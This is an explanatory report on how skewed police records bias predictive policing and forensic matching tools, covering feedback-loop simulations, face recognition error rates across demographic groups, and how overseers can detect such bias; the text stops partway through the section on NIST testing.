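# Bias from unrepresentative data in predictive policing and automated forensics, and how human overseers can detect and correct it

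## How the tools work and how their data can mislead

Predictive policing uses software to forecast where crime will happen or who will take part in it. Automated forensics uses software to compare a trace from a crime, such as a face on video, a DNA stain or a recorded voice, with known people. Both depend on records such as arrests, emergency calls, custody photographs and DNA samples. These data are unrepresentative when some groups, places or events appear in them more or less often than in the population where police use the tool, or when police record some of them differently from others. The software's errors can then fall more heavily on some people than on others.

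Suppose a city has two districts of equal size, where the same share of residents use illegal drugs. If police send twice as many patrols to the east as to the west, they will record about twice as many drug offences there. Software that learns from those records will rate the east as twice as risky, even if none of the records were falsified, and a commander who trusts the software will keep the patrols where they are.

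### The tools

*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) divides forecasting systems into place-based ones, which predict where a crime may occur in a given period, and person-based ones, which predict who will commit a crime or be the victim of one.

A place-based tool typically takes in the type, place and time of past crimes and puts out a list of map squares for officers to patrol. PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, published its method, which comes from the study of earthquakes: one crime raises the chance of others nearby, as a tremor sets off aftershocks. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, give the general form. The expected rate of crime λ at a point (x, y) and time t is

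λ(x, y, t) = μ(x, y) + Σ g(t − tₖ, x − xₖ, y − yₖ)

where μ is the background rate of the place and each past crime k adds a boost g that fades with time and distance. The software adds up λ over each square of a grid and flags the highest totals. The older practice of hot-spot policing, which Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compare with it in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, also sends officers to high-crime areas, but on simpler statistics. Nothing in the formula separates a crime that happened from a crime that reached the police. What it counts is records.

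One person-based tool, Chicago's Strategic Subject List, was in use in some version from 2012. It ranked people by their risk of becoming a victim or an offender in a shooting or homicide. According to Richardson and colleagues, its inputs included how often a person had been the victim of a shooting or assault, age at latest arrest, gang affiliation, and past arrests for violence, weapons and narcotics. It assigned each person a risk tier from very low to very high, and the version that became public in 2017 covered 398,684 people. Police used it to choose whom to visit with a warning, and under a directive, they were to seek the "highest possible charges" if they later arrested someone they had warned. Courts use a milder kind of person-based tool, the risk assessment instrument, which turns arrest history and age into a score for the chance of re-arrest. Judges in most US states can consult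 one before trial or at sentencing.

Unlike the forecasting tools, which make predictions, face search software compares images. According to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which briefs the UK Parliament, the software finds a face in an image, turns its features into a numerical template, and scores how similar that template is to others in a database. The picture of the unknown person is the probe image, the stored pictures are the reference database, and the ranked look-alikes the software returns are the candidate list. The software returns a candidate only if its similarity score is above the match threshold.

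British police use face search in three ways, which the government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) sets out:

- In retrospective search, an operator submits a still from CCTV, a phone or social media after a crime, and the software compares it with photographs of people taken on arrest. The operator examines the results by eye and passes any likely match to an investigating officer. Forces run over 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database.
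- In live search, cameras scan passers-by against a watchlist, and an officer on the street decides whether to stop the person who triggered an alert.
- In officer-initiated search, an officer photographs someone with a mobile app to check who they are, without an arrest.

Forensic software compares a DNA profile from a crime stain, or a recording of an unknown speaker, with a sample from the suspect. It usually produces a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect is the source than if an unrelated person is. The odds of guilt also depend on the other evidence, so a ratio of 1,000 does not mean the suspect is 1,000 times more likely to be guilty than innocent. A forensic scientist interprets the ratio for investigators and the court.

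Calculating the "unrelated person" half of the ratio requires data on how common the DNA type or the voice is among other people. For a simple unmixed stain, a type that occurs in 1 person in 100 gives a ratio of 100. If 1 person in 20 has the type in the community the offender might come from, the ratio should be 20, and the software has overstated the evidence fivefold.

### Errors and how to count them

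A false positive is a wrong hit, such as a flagged square where no crime follows, a person rated high-risk who does not offend, or a candidate who is not the person in the probe image. A false negative is a crime, an offender or a match that the tool misses.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) defines two measures that most of the British evidence on retrospective face search relies on. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a candidate above the threshold. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person. Raising the threshold lowers both. When the laboratory tested the software behind the Police National Database, a threshold of 0.9 gave a TPIR of 91.9% and no false positives. At 0.8, the TPIR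 was 99.0% and the FPIR 2.7%, and at 0.7 they were 99.8% and 32.6%. With no threshold, every search for someone not in the database returns a list of wrong people.

Live search uses a different denominator. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) divides false alerts by everyone who walks past the camera, and advises that the result should be 0.1% or less in most settings. By POST's figures, 2,067 of 2,077 Metropolitan Police alerts in 2024–25 were correct, so an officer acting on an alert would have had the wrong person about 0.5% of the time. The published false positive rate, which measures the risk to a passer-by, is only 0.0003% because nearly everyone who passes a camera triggers no alert. Misses are harder to count, since nobody knows which wanted people walked by. The College's method is to put known people, such as police staff, on a test watchlist and count how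 often the system picks them out.

### Five datasets that can each be skewed

Training data are the examples from which a model learns to make predictions or measure similarity. A face matcher learns from large collections of photographs, and a crime forecaster learns from past incidents.

A face search can only return people whose photographs are in the police's reference database, so a group that police arrest more often has more faces exposed to a false match. An official review found that a "sizeable portion" of the custody images that Scottish police collected between 2019 and 2024 is unusable for face search because of poor quality, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*.

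Someone also has to choose the threshold, based on error rates for a set of images. If the set has few images of one group, a threshold that looks safe on average can be unsafe for that group.

Test data can make a tool look more accurate than it is in the same way. The National Physical Laboratory searched for 401 volunteers among roughly 180,000 custody photographs, with about 30,000 from each of six combinations of sex and ethnicity so that groups could be compared fairly. But the volunteers' pictures were generally of good quality, and a blurred still from a shop camera is harder to match.

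The last dataset is easy to overlook because it consists of the cases that police choose to submit. The laboratory reweighted its results to see how the mix of probe images affects searches in which the person sought is not in the database and no threshold applies. With equal numbers of probes from each group, White men made up 13% of the top-ranked candidates, all of whom were wrong. With probes in proportion to police arrests, White men made up 47%, while the share of Black women fell from 20% to 4%. An audit of the software alone would miss the effect of the probe mix, which the laboratory concluded can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

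### Faults in the data

Under-coverage means that the data contain too few examples of a group for the tool to work well on that group. POST warns that facial recognition software can become biased when its training data lack diversity. The National Physical Laboratory found more false positives for Black and Asian faces than for White ones, but its test measured the software's outputs, so it cannot show that the training photographs were the cause.

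Unequal reporting by victims affects a much larger part of police records than patrolling does. Victims and witnesses report around 80% of the crimes that reach the police, while officers on the scene report about 6%, according to figures cited in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). A reported incident enters the records because a victim or witness told the police, and a discovered incident because officers saw it. PredPol has used this distinction to defend its product, saying that it relies on victims' reports and leaves out drug offences and traffic citations.

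Akpinar and colleagues tested that defence with simulated crime in Bogotá, using survey data in which 13% to 33% of victims reported crimes to the police, depending on the district. In Usaquén, which had the lowest reporting rate and the highest rate of victimisation, a PredPol-style model flagged on average only 20.4% of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims report, it flagged 126.1%. Using victims' reports therefore shifts the bias but does not remove it. An overseer also cannot guess the direction of the bias from who lives in a district. One American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite found the highest reporting rate for assaults in which offender and victim were both Black.

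Some records are false or come from unlawful policing. Richardson and colleagues call these "dirty data", and describe New York officers who planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas. They also report that Los Angeles police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. The error was discovered only in 2015, after the department had begun working with PredPol, though there is no evidence on whether the faulty records went into the system.

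Data also become outdated. After Freddie Gray died in 2015 from injuries he suffered in Baltimore police custody, the city's police scaled back enforcement for about a month. Semsar and colleagues recount that arrests fell while homicides and shootings rose. A model trained on the previous year's arrests would have reflected patterns that no longer held. Software becomes outdated too. The Police National Database was still using a 2020 version of its face matcher in 2025, as Biometric Update noted in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

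### Label bias, with numbers

Label bias is a systematic gap between what the data record, such as arrests, and what the tool is meant to predict, such as crimes. It is the fault in the two-district city example, and the hardest to detect from the data alone.

Suppose each district has 1,000 adults and 10% of them commit a drug offence in a given year. Police detect 20% of offenders in the west and 40% in the east. Police records then contain 20 people from the west and 40 from the east, or 2% and 4% of adults. A model that fits these records perfectly predicts that the rate in the east is twice the rate in the west, although the true rates are equal.

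The standard check is to hold back some records, or wait for next year's, and see whether the predictions match. Here they match exactly, because the held-back records came through the same patrols. A model that gave both districts equal risk would be right about crime and would fail the test. The trouble is that the recorded rate is the offending rate multiplied by the detection rate, and the file contains only the product. Two very different cities leave identical records:

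| | Offending, west / east | Detection, west / east | Recorded, west / east |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal offending | 10% / 10% | 20% / 40% | 2% / 4% |
| Equal detection | 10% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 2% / 4% |

Telling them apart requires information from outside the file. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac used a national health survey to estimate drug use across Oakland, California, and compared it with police drug records from 2010. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more recorded drug crime than the areas outside them, while estimated use was fairly even across the city. Critics objected that people do not always take drugs where they live. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that most drug use happens indoors and that roughly 65% of the incidents were for possession, not dealing. That is a reasonable defence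 of a rough baseline, which could be quite inaccurate without accounting for a gap of 200 to 1.

Risk scores have the same problem. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) calculated four instruments' scores for 10,000 people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than White people of the same sex and similar age and arrest record. The researchers then used national surveys to estimate how many offences in each group had never led to an arrest, and added simulated offences to people's histories to account for them. Among people with similar offending in these partly simulated histories, the gap was 4.5 to 11.0 points. Its exact size depends on whether national arrest rates hold in Harris County. Still, comparing people by arrests alone would have missed most of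 the gap.

Label bias can also run in the opposite direction. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, studied violent incidents known to police in 16 US states and found that for assault and robbery, arrest rates were generally higher for White offenders. Much of the difference arose because police agencies with a larger share of Black offenders solved fewer cases. An overseer therefore has to check for label bias separately for each offence and place.

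Label bias can also grow through a feedback loop, in which predictions determine where police look and what they find there becomes the next training data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) models this loop as repeated draws from an urn.

### Who does the checking

An overseer is anyone responsible for checking the tool. Reviewers work closest to the output, each checking a single candidate list, alert or risk score at a time. They can catch a bad match but cannot see an error rate in a single case. They may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Supervisors decide how the tool runs. In British live search, a senior officer judges how many false alerts are acceptable, and the threshold is set accordingly.

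Auditors look at results in bulk. They may work inside the force or outside it, as the National Physical Laboratory does. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, reports in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that Essex Police paused live face search after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, before the regulator's auditors arrived.

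Regulators can examine many forces at once. In Britain, several regulators have partial responsibility for face search, including the ICO, the equality commission, the police inspectorate and a biometrics commissioner. The government calls this arrangement "fragmented" in its factsheet. On 4 November 2026, the Home Office announced a single independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

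Courts are the last check, and they can compel change. The Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had not fully complied with privacy, data protection and equality law in two live search pilots. In the United States, federal judges have supervised the reform of whole police departments. But Richardson and colleagues point out that these orders deal with officers' conduct, and that once a department has met them, the records left by the old conduct receive little or no attention.

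## Models and simulations of feedback loops

Nobody has a complete list of the crimes in a real city, so researchers cannot measure directly how far a police database diverges from the true crime rates over time. They instead simulate cities, wholly or partly invented, in which they set the true crime rates themselves. They run a forecasting method for hundreds of simulated days and compare where it sends patrols with where the crime is. These simulations can show that a feedback loop is possible and what strengthens or weakens it, but they cannot show that any particular police force has one, because the results depend on the researchers' assumptions about officers, victims and offenders.

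### The urn model

The simplest of these cities has two districts, A and B, and one police officer. Danielle Ensign and four colleagues described it in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* using an urn of coloured balls, a standard device in probability theory. Each ball is one incident in the police records, and its colour shows which district the incident came from. A day has three steps:

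1. The officer draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back. The colour decides which district gets the patrol, so a district with 60% of the recorded incidents has a 60% chance of being chosen.
2. In that district, the officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate.
3. If there is a discovery, the officer adds a new ball of the same colour. If not, the urn stays as it was.

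The district without a patrol gains no ball, even if crimes occurred there that day. The aim is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime. The model assumes, in the software's favor, that the officer finds crime equally well in both districts and always records it correctly. Any distortion must therefore come from the feedback loop or the initial records.

Suppose the urn starts with 6 balls for A and 4 for B, perhaps because A had more patrols in the past, but the crime rate is 0.5 in both. On the first day, the chance of adding an A ball is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the chance of adding a B ball is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. This 3 to 2 ratio matches the one already in the urn, so A's expected share stays at 60% every day, and collecting more data does not correct the initial imbalance.

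In each run, A's share drifts before settling at a value drawn at random from a Beta(6, 4) distribution, which has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. B ends up with more patrols than A in roughly one run in four, although the districts differ only in their starting records and luck. Starting with 600 and 400 balls gives the same mean but a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, so a long skewed history is harder to reverse than a short one.

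Now let the crime rates be 0.5 in A and 0.4 in B. A has 5/9 of the crime, so it should get about 56% of the patrols. From the same start, the chance of a new A ball is 0.30 and the chance of a new B ball is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. About 65% of new balls are therefore A's, which pushes its share above 60%. If A's current share is x, its share of new balls is

0.5x / (0.5x + 0.4(1 − x))

This is larger than x for any x between 0 and 1, so A's share tends to 100%, and would do so even if A had started with 4 balls and B with 6. The difference in crime need not be large. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, two districts have crime rates of 10% and 11%, and the district with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol.

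The feedback loop can be slow. If one ignores chance, A's share in the ten-ball example passes 90% only when the urn holds about 52,000 balls. The loop runs faster when the software discards old incidents, as PredPol does by training on a limited window of past data. The urn then stays small, so each new discovery makes up a larger share of it.

### Adding victims' reports

Most police records do not come from patrols. A second version of the urn therefore adds reported incidents, which arrive every day from both districts wherever the officer goes. Discoveries get a weight w and reports a weight 1 − w. If victims report crime in proportion to the true rates, the expected additions on a day when A's share is x are:

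- for A, 0.5wx + 0.5(1 − w)
- for B, 0.4w(1 − x) + 0.4(1 − w)

The urn settles where A's share of the new balls equals its share of the old ones. Solving for x gives these long-run shares, against a correct value of 55.6%:

| Weight on discoveries | A's long-run share of patrols |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 74.5% |
| 50% | 58.3% |
| 10% | 55.9% |
| 0% | 55.6% |

Ensign and colleagues correctly conclude that reported incidents can weaken the runaway effect but not remove it entirely. Still, the table shows that the error shrinks quickly as victims' reports get more weight. With equal weights, it is less than 3 percentage points. The error is larger when the districts' crime rates differ more. With rates of 0.5 and 0.1 and equal weights, A gets 90% of the patrols when it should get 83%. When the two crime rates are the same, any weight on victims' reports eventually brings A's share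 to 50%.

The urn model gives strong reason to expect a runaway loop for drug possession, where there is usually no victim to call the police, but little reason to expect one for burglary or robbery, where nearly all records start with a victim. The conclusion about burglary and robbery depends on victims in both districts being equally likely to report.

### A correction

The loop arises because the officer counts incidents without allowing for how often each district is patrolled. Ensign and colleagues correct this with a second draw. After a discovery, the officer draws another ball and adds a ball for the discovery only if the drawn ball has the other district's colour. A discovery in A therefore adds a ball with probability equal to B's share of the urn, and a discovery in B does so with probability equal to A's share.

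With 6 and 4 balls and crime rates of 0.5 and 0.4, the chances of an addition become:

- for A, 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12
- for B, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096

The two chances are in the ratio 5 to 4, the same as the crime rates. This holds for any mix of balls because both chances contain the factor x(1 − x), which cancels. A's share therefore tends to 5/9, the correct answer, which agrees with the paper's general result.

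In this example, the correction discards 53% of discoveries. One can instead keep them all and divide each by its district's chance of getting the patrol, as survey statisticians do when some people are more likely than others to be sampled. When the records also contain victims' reports, the filter should apply only to discoveries, since reports do not depend on where the officer went.

To test the correction, Ensign and colleagues used records and drug-use estimates from Oakland, California. The neighbourhood with the most recorded drug incidents had 609, and the next had 379. Based on estimated drug use, the first should have received 56.7% of the patrols. They simulated the urn 1,000 times, for 1,000 days each time, with each ball having a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Without the correction, the first neighbourhood's share went to 100% when the model used discoveries alone, and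 settled closer to the right value but still missed it when discoveries and reports were weighted equally. With the correction, the share settled at about the right value in both cases.

They then tried PredPol's published algorithm, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of data. Over 300 simulated years, its forecasts varied wildly from run to run and did not settle at the right ratio. When the researchers filtered the discoveries first, the forecasts fluctuated noisily around the right ratio. The filter changes only the software's input, so a police force could in principle apply it without seeing the vendor's code.

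However, the correction accounts only for where officers go, not for what they do there, which limits how much bias it can remove. Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but officers stop more people in A and so discover twice as much crime per visit. The corrected urn will still give A two thirds of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might stop working if discoveries and reports do not track true crime.

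### Oakland

The Oakland data came from Lum and Isaac, who compared drug records with a health survey and showed how unevenly police had recorded drug crime across the city. In the same study, they ran PredPol's published algorithm on those records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each grid square.

The software would have directed police to Black residents at roughly twice the rate of White residents, and to people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate. Estimated drug use was about the same in all these groups. The simulated patrols did not change the data, so the disparity came from the skew already in the records, not from a feedback loop.

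In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac added the feedback loop. Whenever the software flagged a square, they increased the number of crimes observed there by 20% and fed the extra crimes into the next day's forecast. The predicted crime rate in flagged squares then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere, compared with a run without the extra crimes. Because they assumed the 20% figure rather than measuring what Oakland patrols find, the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

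Oakland police never used these forecasts. The study did not involve actual PredPol predictions, as The Markup (2021) noted, and few independent reviews exist because vendors have not released their raw data. According to The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, the city set aside $158,400 over two years to buy PredPol, but the police cancelled the purchase after an internal committee found no credible evidence that the software reduces crime and worried about its effect on minority neighbourhoods.

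In her HRDAG article, Lum answered PredPol's defence that it leaves out drug offences and arrests. She wrote that the Oakland file contained crime reports, including incidents that led to no arrest, and so was very similar to the data PredPol uses. She and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys provide an independent estimate to compare with the police data. She argued more broadly that differences in police attention or in victims' reporting will bias any police data, and that software will not remove the bias.

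Leaving out drug offences and arrests removes much of the data that could drive a feedback loop, and the urn model suggests that any remaining loop would be modest. The Oakland figures are therefore weak evidence about software that forecasts only burglary and car theft, but they are a good reason not to forecast drug crime from police records. In 2016 the US National Institute of Justice ran a forecasting contest that, by Lum's account, required entrants to use past police data to predict where drug crime would occur.

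### Bogotá

The Bogotá simulation by Akpinar and colleagues examines software that learns only from victims' reports. They took victimisation and reporting rates for each of 19 districts from a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people by the city's chamber of commerce. They used these rates to generate six years of artificial crimes, then deleted the share that victims in each district would not have reported. They trained one PredPol-style model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. Every day for 189 days, each model picked the 50 one-kilometre squares it rated riskiest, or about 5.7% of the city. The researchers repeated the simulation 50 times.

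The model given data on all crimes chose roughly the right number of squares as hot spots in every district. With the model given only reported crimes, the amount of true crime a square needed to become a hot spot varied by district. On average, a square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims report crimes, needed 2.7 times as much as one in Kennedy, where 28% do.

The districts that lost out were not always poor. Usaquén, where victims report least, is one of the wealthiest in the city. Akpinar and colleagues found no clear link between reporting and wealth at district level. They suggest that Usaquén's rate is low partly because it has more burglary and theft than other districts, and people are less likely to report crimes they consider minor. In another city, or across smaller areas, reporting rates could follow income or race more closely.

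The researchers tried to correct for underreporting by dividing each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate. In the simulation, this brought the number of hot spots in most districts close to the correct number, but the hot spots were often in the wrong squares. A single rate for a whole district doesn't show where in the district the unreported crimes happened. To find that out, the researchers would need to survey each of hundreds of small areas separately.

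This fault differs from the one in the urn model. The Bogotá simulation contains no patrols, so it cannot produce a runaway feedback loop. An urn model updated only with victims' reports would not produce one either. If two districts had equal crime but the reporting rates of Kennedy and Usaquén, Kennedy's share of patrols would settle at 28 / (28 + 13), or 68%. The urn correction would not help, because it does not adjust victims' reports. An overseer who looks only for a growing concentration of patrols would miss this bias, because it is present from the first day and may never grow.

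### Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues simulated PredPol and conventional hot-spot policing side by side in Baltimore. This allowed them to compare the software with what police would have done without it, a comparison missing from the urn model and the Oakland study. They represented the conventional method with a density map, which blurs past crimes into a smooth surface, and sent officers to the peaks. One version of the map used the last month of crimes, as police commonly do, and another used at least a year, to match PredPol's data.

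The simulation covered 300 days from 1 January 2019 and used real crime records to represent true crime. Each day, officers went where the method under test assigned them and detected some of that day's crimes. The next day's forecast used those detections and, in some versions, victims' reports of a random 40% of all crimes. The eight scenarios combined 40 or 400 officers, detections with or without victims' reports, and all crimes or only aggravated assaults. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times.

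On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight scenarios. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in five scenarios based on their average share of the police, and in six based on each neighbourhood's share of police compared with its share of crime.

The trends were less favourable to PredPol. Under PredPol, the distribution of police among neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight scenarios, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the one-year map. Conventional hot-spot policing thus had feedback loops too, and a force that replaced PredPol with a map of last month's crimes would not escape them. But PredPol's bias grew fastest on most measures, and by the last day the one-year map was detecting the most crime in six of the eight scenarios. A trial of a few months could therefore make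 PredPol look better than it would after several years.

The direction of the drift depended on which crimes were in the data. PredPol moved officers towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but towards White ones in most scenarios when it used all crimes. With all crimes, the neighbourhoods it most often over-policed included Mount Vernon and Canton, which are mostly White. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations, so in some scenarios the drift towards White neighbourhoods narrowed the racial gap in policing for a while. A longer run might have reopened the gap in the other direction.

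Two design choices limit how well these results apply to the real Baltimore. First, the researchers treated recorded crime as all crime. If past policing left crimes in some neighbourhoods unrecorded, the simulation treats those neighbourhoods as safer than they were, and its fairness measures contain the same error. Second, the researchers applied the same 40% reporting rate everywhere, so the simulation cannot reproduce the bias from uneven reporting found in Bogotá.

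Second, a single officer in a neighbourhood is assumed to have a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, and two officers a 75% chance. Real patrols detect far less, since officers discover only a small share of the crimes in police records. The assumption probably makes the feedback loop too strong, so the ranking of the methods is more useful than the speed at which any of them went wrong.

### Is the data or the model to blame?

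Akpinar and colleagues attributed the bias in Bogotá to the data. To check this, they replaced the PredPol-style model with a simple moving average of past crime in each square and found much the same distortion. Lum similarly argued that any reasonable model would have given very similar predictions from the Oakland records.

Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, reached the opposite conclusion. PredPol's earthquake formula assumes that one crime makes others nearby more likely. To test the formula where this assumption is false, they simulated crimes scattered completely at random over a grid of 1,600 squares. Police recorded 30% of crimes by default, and a larger share in squares with a high forecast. A feedback loop was visible by day 10. By day 48 the squares had split into a heavily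 policed group and a lightly policed one, although crime was equally likely in all of them. Squares that happened to have a few more crimes early on were sent more police, who then recorded more crimes there, which kept the forecast high.

Chapman and colleagues blame the choice of predictive model, since the data had no bias to begin with. This is hard to accept in full, because when they switched off the recording model in a control experiment, so that patrols no longer affected the data, PredPol usually identified random crime as random. The loop also did not appear when patrols added little to the default recording rate. Semsar and colleagues object that switching off the recording model changes the data but not the predictive model, so it cannot show that the predictive model is at fault. With sparser crime data resembling police records from Kent in England, Chapman and colleagues saw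 less self-reinforcement and called the result inconclusive.

The evidence for blaming only the data is also inconclusive. The two models in Bogotá are similar. As Akpinar and colleagues point out, both forecast crime from a weighted average of recent incidents nearby, so their agreement does not show that a very different model would do the same. In Baltimore, where the methods differed more, PredPol and the density maps gave different results from the same records.

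Much of the disagreement disappears once the question of whether patrols will concentrate is separated from the question of who will bear the concentration. In the urn model, whether patrols concentrate depends on the rule that turns discoveries into patrols, and it can happen even with perfectly fair starting data. An urn that starts with 5 balls for each district and equal crime rates still drifts to an arbitrary split, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Chance determines who bears the concentration when the starting data are fair, but when records are skewed, it tends to fall on the people whom police already watched most closely. A police force that cleaned up its historical records but kept feeding in new discoveries could start a new loop, and one that changed its forecasting formula but kept relying on victims' reports would still neglect places where people do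 not call the police.

### How much misclassification matters

Officers can also bias the records by writing down the wrong offence. In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2018), P. Jeffrey Brantingham tested how much of this misrecording it takes to distort a forecast. Brantingham, an anthropologist, co-founded PredPol and so had a stake in the answer, but his method is clear enough for others to check.

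Brantingham argues that an officer who is prejudiced against a group will tend to play down a crime when the victim belongs to it, for example by recording a burglary as vandalism, and to exaggerate a crime when the suspect belongs to it. Downgrading crimes makes a neighbourhood look safer and leads to too few patrols, while upgrading them leads to too many. Since police learn of most crimes from the public, he expects downgrading to be the more common error.

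He then simulated about 620 crimes at a single location and fitted PredPol's formula to them. To imitate downgrading, he deleted between 2% and 20% of the crimes at random and refitted the formula. To imitate upgrading, he added the same percentages. He compared the resulting estimates with the spread across five error-free simulations. Downgrading was hard to tell apart from this natural variation until it affected about 20% of the crimes. Upgrading became a concern above about 5%.

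These thresholds show how much bias an analyst could fail to notice at one location, not how much is harmless. The estimated background crime rate fell steadily as Brantingham deleted more crimes. If officers downgraded 10% of burglaries throughout a district, random variation would partly cancel out across its many squares, but the downward shift would not. Brantingham also notes that a small bias can matter a great deal near the cut-off for patrols. If police patrol the 20 riskiest squares, some missing crimes may push the twentieth off the list, though they would not displace the first.

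He deleted and added crimes at random, which he concedes is not particularly realistic, and he did not let the forecasts influence later records. The changes he tested were also small compared with the gaps in victims' reporting. In Bogotá, police recorded about 61% fewer incidents per crime in Usaquén than in the districts where victims reported most, which is three times the largest reduction he tested.

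### Testing the assumptions

Patrols do not prevent crime in any of these simulations, although that is why police send them. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) describes research in which concentrating police at hot spots reduced crime without moving it to nearby areas. Akpinar and colleagues cite a Pittsburgh trial in which serious violence reportedly fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones, with only 4 arrests in 20,000 patrols. Patrols that prevent crimes and make few arrests add little to the records, and may even reduce the number of crimes recorded.

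If patrols deter crime, fewer recorded crimes could lower the forecast, and the software would then send officers away from the places where they were preventing the most crime. Deterrence therefore weakens the argument that patrols will keep concentrating in the same places, but it does not make the data more accurate. Its effect on records also varies by offence. For offences that police discover mainly through stops and searches, extra patrols can produce more records even if fewer people are offending.

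The urn model and the random-crime experiments also simplify by keeping crime rates fixed. The Baltimore study used real records, in which crime moved around the city over the year. Instead of growing steadily, the bias sometimes shrank when crime rose in a new area, then grew again as patrols concentrated there.

Reporting rates can also change, partly in response to policing. Akpinar and colleagues cite research from Milwaukee finding that residents, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, were far less likely to report crime after news broke of police violence against an unarmed Black man. Heavy-handed patrols could therefore reduce victims' reports from a district while increasing the number of crimes police discover themselves. A simulation of crime policy in Bolivia, *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), makes the chance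 of a report depend on trust in institutions. It counts victims separately from police reports, so that a rise in reports after a reform is not mistaken for a rise in crime.

The simulations with patrols also assume that officers go where the software sends them. In practice some will ignore it, which weakens the link between forecasts and new records. Semsar and colleagues point out that others may be more suspicious of people in a flagged area and so discover more crime per visit, which would strengthen the loop. A trial in Los Angeles found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when the software chose the patrol areas and days when analysts did, but it did not measure long-term effects on patrols.

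The rule for turning forecasts into patrols matters just as much. In the urn model, a district with 40% of the records gets 40% of the visits, whereas PredPol's customers normally patrol only the highest-ranked squares. If the officer in the ten-ball example always went to the district with more balls, A would get every patrol from the first day, even if crime rates were equal. The correction would then fail, because reweighting cannot recover crimes in a district that nobody visits. The correction works only if every area has some chance of a patrol and the force knows what that chance was.

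A police force has most control over the last assumption, that discoveries enter the training data. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, used predictions of homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault to choose patrol areas, specifically to avoid a loop driven by arrests for drug offences and other victimless crimes. An overseer can check whether a force has done the same by looking at the list of offences in the training data, provided that the records also show whether each incident came from a caller or from an officer on patrol.

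## Tests of face recognition across demographic groups

Face recognition is easier to check than a crime forecast because a tester who knows who is in every photograph can count the mistakes and compare them between groups. The best-known early test of face software, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), found that commercial products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. But those products classified faces as male or female rather than identifying people, so the study cannot show how often a police search returns the wrong person.

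The US standards institute, NIST, tested identification itself in 2019. It advised caution in drawing conclusions from earlier studies such as Buolamwini's, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of ‘bias’ in facial biometrics*. But NIST's own tests found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often differed by a factor of less than 3. In American police photographs, false positive rates were highest for American Indians and were also raised for Black and Asian people.

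NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false negatives and false positives arise differently. False negatives depend heavily on the picture, because a camera may underexpose dark skin or capture a very tall person at a bad angle. False positives happen even with pristine photographs, when the software gives two different people a high similarity score. One reason may be that the training data has too few pictures of a group.

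### How large the gaps are now

NIST still tests algorithms that developers submit. To test searches, it compares 858,000 high-quality probe images, like those in visa applications, against a reference database of about 728,000 border-crossing photographs. It compares results for men and women from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe, using country of birth because it has no records of ethnicity. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that Eastern European women have a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.2%, then applies that threshold to everyone.

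The size of the gap depends on the algorithm. In examples from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), the false positive identification rate for East Asian women was roughly 40% of searches, about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women, and the rate for West African women was about 19 times that baseline. Another algorithm kept every group within three times the Eastern European women's rate. NIST judges that leading algorithms are very accurate but generally still distribute their errors unevenly. False positives tend to be more common for women, for Asian and African faces, and for the old and the very young, although NIST has found that some Chinese algorithms produce more false matches for Europeans.

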